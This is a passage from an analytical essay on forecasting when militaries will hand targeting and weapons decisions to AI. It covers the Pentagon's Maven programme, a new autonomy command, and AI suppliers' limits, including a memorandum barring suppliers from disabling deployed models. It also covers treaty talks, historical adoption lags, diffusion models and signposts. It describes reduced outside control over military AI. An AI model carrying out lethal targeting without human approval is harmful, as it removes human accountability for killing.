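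Maven's three dates fit this pattern. If the strikes of February 2024 count as the first convincing demonstration, routine reliance on Maven came two years later, in Iran. The order to make Maven a formal programme came in March 2026, after the war had begun. None of these dates is for level 3. Computing power may also limit what comes next because, according to Mazol, the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

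The Pentagon is trying to change military career paths as well as software. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and promised new career paths for autonomy specialists in every service. It also describes a memo of 30 November, under which the Pentagon is to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which need action by Congress, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

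This would combine the mechanisms in Posen's and Rosen's theories, because civilians would create the promotion pathway. But the new careers are for people who operate robots and drones, not for the commanders who decide how much of a targeting process to hand over to AI.

Nichols, who runs dozens of AI agents on computers in his basement as a hobby, argues that the military should treat such agents as subordinates, with a human commander who sets their mission and takes responsibility for the risk. Officers would lose individual decisions but keep their standing as commanders. Tanks also gave cavalrymen a way to keep their standing, but tank units were proven, while nobody has yet shown that one person can take responsibility for dozens of agents in combat.

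### Limits set by AI suppliers

A company that supplies an AI model to a military can set conditions on its use, train it to refuse some requests, and in some arrangements change it or switch it off later. The supplier can therefore limit delegation even when generals and politicians want more. Older theories of military innovation assume instead that a force can use the weapons it has bought however it likes.

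In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute reached a crisis just as the war with Iran began. Central Command still used Claude to help choose targets, because Anthropic's limits allowed systems in which people approved the strikes. The company's objection applied to fully autonomous weapons (level 4) and did not affect how carefully people reviewed targets before approving strikes (level 2).

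The government responded by making it harder for AI companies to refuse it. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In June the president's memorandum, NSPM-11, barred companies from disabling models that the government had deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as an offer to work more closely with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

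A supplier's refusal can delay a use of AI by months if the military has no other supplier and must find a substitute, but with eight suppliers, a refusal matters only if the others also refuse or have much weaker models. Suppliers' limits are therefore more likely to delay delegation briefly than to prevent it, though they could matter more in countries that depend on one foreign company. Nichols wants military units to run models they control, which would remove most of the supplier's influence.

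### The directive, the summit and Geneva

NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for revising Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a revision by early December. It may have changed its practice through internal guidance, but the last published text is still the 2023 version, so forecasters have no new date of formal authorisation to record.

Some in Congress worried about the direction of the revision. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to use their judgment. The memorandum's stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego).

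Revising the directive would probably affect weapons more than Maven. The 2023 text treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). An officer who approves a target from Maven's list has arguably selected it, even after a very brief look. Tan points out that some weapons can already act autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because policy requires it, so a new policy could immediately move them to level 3 or 4 without new engineering.

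In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

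Even Bessent's version would not rule out levels 2 and 3. It would rule out level 4 only if launching the weapon did not count as taking part.

In the same month, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. They could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Most states wanted one, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the meeting (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia were reluctant (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*).

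UN talks in Geneva on an autonomous weapons treaty ended on 21 November after Russian objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The convention under which the talks were held works by consensus, so any one of its 128 states can block a stronger result.

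The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might restrain many armies, but probably not the ones closest to using them.

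## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

To make a forecast that people can check, a forecaster needs a narrow question, a deadline and a probability. The prediction that "armies will soon let AI choose targets" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which army, which targets or how soon. The forecaster can base a starting estimate on how long professions took to adopt earlier technology, then adjust it for the chance of war and for how much AI differs from that technology.

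### Questions that somebody can settle

A forecasting question should name the force, the decision, the level of delegation, the deadline and the evidence that would settle it. It should also specify whether it is about permission, a single use or routine reliance, because these can happen years apart.

| Level | Decision | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | By the end of 2028, will half the planners in a US regional command use AI every week to draft plans? | Official survey or audit |
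| 2 | Secrecy | By the end of 2029, will software propose the classification of most new documents in one US service, with a person approving each? | Official audit |
| 3 | Defending bases | By the end of 2030, will US doctrine make automatic fire the normal setting for an anti-drone weapon that an operator can stop? | Published doctrine |
| 3 | Choosing buildings to bomb | By the end of 2031, will a US headquarters strike targets from a software-made list unless an officer objects in time? | Rules, testimony or an official investigation |
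| 4 | Attack drones | By the end of 2029, will Russia or Ukraine launch 1,000 drones in a year that choose their own targets and that nobody can call back? | Captured drones, examined by two independent groups |

The question about secrecy is based on a real programme. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon wants AI to help replace outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents. These decisions could reach level 3 well before decisions to strike, because officials can correct many classification mistakes later.

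What a forecasting question covers depends heavily on its wording. A 2025 question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks when any G-20 country will have fully autonomous lethal AI weapons in service, with no human in the loop. That wording would arguably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, although an operator can stop it. A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, is more careful. *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* counts a strike even if a person was supervising, provided the AI attacked before that person intervened, so it covers both level 3 and level 4. But it requires the AI to be generative, which would exclude a drone that used ordinary image recognition. Tan points out that people do not agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is, so it is safer for a question to describe what the machine does.

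If a headquarters delegates decisions to AI in secret, the question will resolve as "no" even though the true answer is "yes". The probability of a "yes" resolution is therefore the chance that delegation happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, the public finds out in time. If these are 40 and 50 per cent, the forecast should be 20 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is the relevant one for people who want to know what armies are doing, whether or not they disclose it.

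### What the past lags add up to

Each lag in the table starts at the first convincing demonstration. Where the dates are open to dispute, the table gives the longest and shortest plausible lags.

| Case | To authorisation | To routine reliance | Did a machine take over a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carrier groups | 14 years or 1 | 15 years or 2 | No |
| US armoured divisions | 22 years or under 1 | 25 years or 2 | No |
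| Predator patrols | 5 years | 7 years | No |
| Ukraine's small attack drones | As little as two weeks for each model | At most 3 years | No |
| Apache and Shadow | 8 years | None after 19 years | No |
| Maven | 2 years | 2 years | Partly, at level 2 |
| Patriot's automatic mode | Under 1 year | At most 12 years, then restricted | Yes |
| Auto GCAS | Over 20 years or 4 | About 25 years or 6 | Yes |
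| Automatic carrier landing | 3 to 12 years | None by 2015, after 58 years | Yes |
| Mortgage underwriting | 1 year | 4 to 7 years | Yes |
| Normal chest X-rays (ChestLink) | Authorised a year before | None after 3 years | Yes, for a few images |

Eight of the eleven cases reached routine reliance. Their median lag is between 3.5 and 9.5 years, depending on which plausible dates are used. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about when to start counting. Maven's lag is two years if counted from the air strikes of February 2024 and nine if counted from the project's creation in 2017. A Belfer Center paper mentions an even earlier possible starting point, DART, a program the United States developed in the late 1980s to plan the transport of people and supplies.

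The cases are also a poor sample. Eight of the eleven come from the American armed forces. Most are included because they became famous, as successes or as persistent failures, and historians seldom study changes that went through quietly.

A table that starts from a demonstration also leaves out reorganisations around technology that never worked as hoped. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes two. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regiments with five "battle groups" per division, designed to survive on a nuclear battlefield. These "Pentomic" divisions proved too small for long fights, and the episode took nearly a decade. In the early 2000s the Army began redesigning itself around automated and unmanned formations under the Future Combat Systems programme. The technology did not mature, and the programme cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled.

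Plummer, a former defence official, concludes that the Pentagon should not reorganise around AI yet. That is reasonable advice, but the Pentomic Army is weak evidence that the Pentagon will be slow, because it shows that a service can remake itself completely around a weapon it has never used in that way. A forecaster should therefore allow for an army that delegates too early and then reverses itself, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

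A median of the successful cases also ignores the failures. A better method divides the number of successes by the total years of waiting for routine reliance across all the cases, including the three unsuccessful ones. For the eleven cases, that total is 176 years using the dates that give the longest waits and 118 using those that give the shortest. Eight successes therefore give a rate of 4.5 or 6.8 per cent a year. Automatic carrier landing accounts for 58 years of each total. Without it the rates rise to 6.8 and 13 per cent, so a fair starting range is 5 to 13 per cent a year.

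### Why early growth says little about the ceiling

Some questions ask how many headquarters will use a system, instead of whether any will. Adoption of this kind often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here F(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, t₀ is the date at which half have adopted, and r sets the speed of adoption. The share reaches 10 per cent ln(9)/r years before t₀ and 90 per cent the same number of years after it, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.4/r, years. That is nearly nine years if r = 0.5 and just over two if r = 2.

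The logistic curve does not explain why anybody adopts. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that separates two reasons:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is the speed of adoption, and 1 − F is the share that has not adopted yet. The term p covers those who adopt regardless of what others do, for instance because a minister orders it. If p is zero, adoption cannot start until someone has already adopted. The term qF covers imitation, which grows as more neighbours have the system.

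In the Bass diffusion model, p is the yearly rate at which headquarters adopt AI without copying others, and q measures how strongly they copy earlier adopters. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, half of all headquarters will have adopted AI about 7.4 years after starting from zero. If orders from above raise p to 0.1, the time falls to 3.6 years. The civilian pressure in Posen's theory largely affects p, while change from below, in which units copy each other, works mainly through q.

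Both formulas assume that every headquarters eventually adopts. To allow for some never adopting, the forecaster multiplies the logistic curve by a ceiling, K, the share that will ever adopt. Early data barely constrain K. Long before the midpoint, t₀, the curve is close to K·exp(r(t − t₀)), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives nearly the same values as a low ceiling with an early one. The two curves below both start at 1 per cent and reach 4 per cent after two years.

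| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 20% |

These curves end 72 percentage points apart, but no realistic survey could distinguish them after two years. Automated mortgage underwriting levelled off at just over 60 per cent of eligible loans, and nobody could have predicted that level from its early growth. Forecasters need other evidence about the ceiling, such as which decisions the law reserves for people.

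Spending is an even less reliable guide. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that the value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Another year of growth at that rate would have brought it to $69 billion. Contract values also don't measure how much the Pentagon uses the AI it buys.

### How much depends on war

Six of the seven military cases that reached routine reliance did so during a war, so using the same yearly chance for war and peace would be misleading. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2031, a US headquarters will strike targets from a software-made list unless an officer objects. Suppose also that the chance is 5 per cent in each year of peace and 40 per cent in each year of a major war, with a 20 per cent chance of such a war lasting all five years. These numbers are illustrative, though 5 per cent is at the low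 end of the range from past cases.

The chance that delegation happens during five years of peace is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. During five years of war it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. Weighting these by the chances of peace and war gives 0.8 × 0.226 + 0.2 × 0.922 = 0.365, or about 37 per cent. The war scenario contributes half of that, even though its probability is only 20 per cent.

| Change to one input | Five-year probability |
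|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Peacetime chance of 2% a year | 26% |
| Peacetime chance of 10% a year | 51% |
| Wartime chance of 20% a year | 32% |
| Wartime chance of 60% a year | 38% |
| 10% chance of war | 30% |
| 40% chance of war | 50% |

The wartime rate makes little difference to the forecast, because five years of war would probably lead to delegation at any of these rates. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating the peacetime rate and the chance of war.

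A forecaster who averages the two rates first will overestimate the five-year probability, because wars tend to continue from one year to the next. The average is 12 per cent a year, which gives 47 per cent over five years, but this assumes a one-in-five chance of war every year, regardless of whether there was war the year before.

If the same inputs held beyond 2031, the median date for delegation would be early 2036, but there would still be a 10 per cent chance that it had not happened by 2067. Reporting only the median would leave out most of this uncertainty.

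"Major war" here means a war with an equal such as China. The 40 per cent isn't meant for a war like the one with Iran, which greatly increased the use of Maven but in which, officially, officers still approved the strikes. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and people there still choose the targets. If the chance of letting machines choose their own targets were 40 per cent each year, the chance of a country not having done so after four years would be only 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. The rate may therefore be too high even for a war with an equal, or the machines may not have been good enough until recently, in which case the count should start later.

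### How earlier forecasts fared

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 predictions for 2020 made in the 1990s. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an Army project and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

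These scores are less encouraging for forecasting delegation, because a prediction counted as true if any developed country had a tested system, sold one or used one experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption, because armies often wait for a war before they field new technology. Most of the scientists gave full marks to a prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, yet no army routinely relied on unmanned tanks in 2020. The scoring also ignored the original writers' caveats and any important technology they had failed to predict.

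Fye and colleagues, whom Kott and Perconti cite, used a test closer to what a dated forecast requires. They counted a prediction as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted waiting time. An event predicted in 2026 for 2036, for example, would have to happen between 2033 and 2039. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts did.

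Kott and Perconti's predictions were much more accurate largely because predicting that something will exist by a given date is easier than predicting when it will arrive. Forecasts of delegation have to estimate both whether the technology will work and when an institution will accept it, so they should give wide date ranges.

Forecasts about delegation itself have little track record. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* notes that a Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025 resolved as "no". One result cannot show whether the forecasters forecast well, since an event with a 30 per cent chance usually does not happen. With enough questions, forecasters can compute a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 37 per cent scores 0.14 if the event does not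 happen and 0.40 if it does. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

### What experts and markets expect

The most direct public forecast is the Metaculus question about a G-20 country. In November 2025 the median date was May 2031. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of a date before late April 2029, the same chance of one after July 2037, and a 7 per cent chance of one after 2049. Only 17 people had taken part. The question is also about fielding a weapon, not relying on it. On Manifold, the chance of a lethal strike by generative AI before 2027 was 11 per cent, but hardly anyone had bet on it.

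Forecasters did not expect a treaty to hinder the handover of military decisions to AI. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 at 5 per cent (*Will the United States sign a Treaty*, 2021). The Geneva talks of November 2026 give no reason to raise that estimate.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 specialists between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of these specialists, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, and 63 per cent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032. But they thought that military use would depend more on trained people, usable data and faster purchasing than on better AI. On this view, the delay before militaries delegate decisions would only begin when human-level AI arrived,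 so its arrival date could not be used as the date of delegation.

Ninety-six per cent of the same specialists said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56 per cent wanted a firm limit on autonomous systems using lethal force without human authorisation. If officials hold similar views, nuclear launch should stay at level 1 or 2 much longer than ordinary strikes. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, and most respondents already worked on AI policy.

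Other forecasts are mostly about assistance. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts about civilian life. Their median forecast was that AI would assist in 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. The specialists in Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025) expected the largest military gains in logistics, intelligence and decision-making, not in "killer robots".

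It would be better to ask a panel about particular decisions, and to ask the same people more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that survey answers depend on the wording, who takes part and any number mentioned first. Repeating the questions at least shows how people respond to new evidence. Another useful precaution is to show participants historical data before they make their estimates, as Anderson-Samways and Delaney did with six forecasters and five policy experts in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*. A panel forecasting delegation could use the lag table in the same way.

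### Do past lags still apply?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it and from people changing how they work. They argue that better models speed up invention, but institutions mostly determine how quickly people change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did.

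The US Army's fitness test shows how long an institution can take to change even when no new technology is involved. Steckler recounts that the Army began developing a replacement for its push-ups, sit-ups and two-mile run in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. It spent those twelve years on research, trials, logistics and an argument with Congress.

One argument for much shorter lags is that software needs no factory and can spread over existing networks, as GenAI.mil did across the Pentagon. Another is that AI can do some of the work that used to slow adoption, such as connecting old databases and writing the code that lets two systems exchange data. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon has had an approved way to use AI for such work since its guidance took effect on 8 September 2026.

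AI is also improving much faster than earlier technologies did. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, that length would double 6.7 times in two years, growing by a factor of about 100. A military that took two years to approve a model would be approving one that could handle a few days' work when newer ones could handle more than a year's. A ten-year lag would span 33 doublings, too many to extrapolate sensibly.

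Most of METR's tasks have answers someone can check, but few military decisions do. Fast AI progress can even lengthen the lag between capability and adoption, because each new version of a system needs fresh tests and officers have less time to learn where it fails.

It helps to divide a lag into parts. The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone took one year from contract to first flight, then six more to be ready for operations. Even if AI had eliminated the first part, the process would still have taken six years. THAAD, an American missile-defence system, shows that rushing the early work can also backfire. Steckler reports that its testing began in 1995 and that years of failures followed, which the manufacturer blamed partly on rushed development. The Army first fielded it in 2008.

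But the slow parts can speed up. Ukraine shortened its approvals drastically, mainly by accepting more risk. Faster progress gives other governments a reason to do the same, because the same delay would leave them further behind. *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* considers an extreme case in which technology advances 30 times faster than before. A military that took three years to buy equipment would then be using equipment about a century out of date, measured by the old pace of progress. The author suggests automating procurement. The factor of 30 is an assumption, and factories might not speed up as much as research. Even so, a lag measured when technology changed slowly may not hold when it changes fast.

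Each side is probably right, but about different levels. Lags of one to three years seem reasonable for software at levels 1 and 2, given Maven's record. Formal delegation at level 3 requires somebody to accept responsibility for the machine's mistakes, which AI cannot do, so past lags should count for more at that level.

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI has raised the peacetime rate can include both possibilities in the calculation. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the rate is still 5 per cent a year and a one-in-four chance that it is now 20. The five-year probability for the question about target lists then rises from 37 to 45 per cent. A one-in-four chance that the old lags no longer apply therefore shifts the forecast about as much as a moderate change in the chance of war.

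### Signs that should move the estimate

Forecasters should decide in advance how much each sign will matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the sign is if delegation is coming than if it is not. If the forecast is 37 per cent, the odds are 0.59. A sign that is three times as likely if delegation is coming raises the odds to 1.76, or a probability of 64 per cent. Most announcements should get a much smaller factor, because the Pentagon often announces changes that do not last.

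The annual defence bill is one of the better indicators for this forecast. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. If these rules became law, they would make level 4 less likely but leave room for level 3, since a supervised weapon with a working stop control could satisfy them. The register would give forecasters some of the error data they lack.

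Career paths offer a way to test Rosen's theory. Vincent describes a memo that set deadlines of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on robotics career fields and 31 December for consulting Congress about the powers of the new Autonomous Warfare Command. What happens to the people in a career field matters more than its creation. Steckler notes that officers in an earlier Army programme for AI scholars had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. If that continues, the estimate for new autonomous units should fall, whatever the Pentagon announces.

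Air defence will probably hand decisions to AI first. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo meant to speed up approval for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Faster purchases alone should hardly change the forecast, but it would be strong evidence of level 3 if units regularly left those weapons in automatic mode.

AI use can also leave traces even when official statements don't mention it. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) searched public government documents for signs of AI-assisted writing and found almost none in 2021, but statistically significant signs in four of ten sources by 2026. This method can detect drafting at level 1, but not whether anyone checked the draft.

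| Sign | When to look | How it should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | Due since 3 September 2026 | Up for weapons at levels 3 and 4 if it drops senior review; little change for target lists |
| Human-control rules in the defence bill | When Congress passes it | Down for level 4; little change for level 3 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | 7 January and 1 October 2027 | Slightly up if it meets both dates; slightly down if it misses them |
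| Promotion of officers who led AI-dependent units | Promotion lists to the early 2030s | Up for new autonomous units |
| Anti-drone weapons left in automatic mode | Exercises and deployments | Up for defensive level 3, with little effect on other decisions |
| Rules of engagement written for autonomous systems | Any time | Strongly up for levels 3 and 4 |
| Staff approve errors planted in a target list | Audits and investigations | Up for effective delegation, even if no rule changes |
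| A machine kills friendly troops | Any time | Down for several years for that weapon, as with Patriot |
| War with an equal power | Any time | Up at every level; use the wartime rate |
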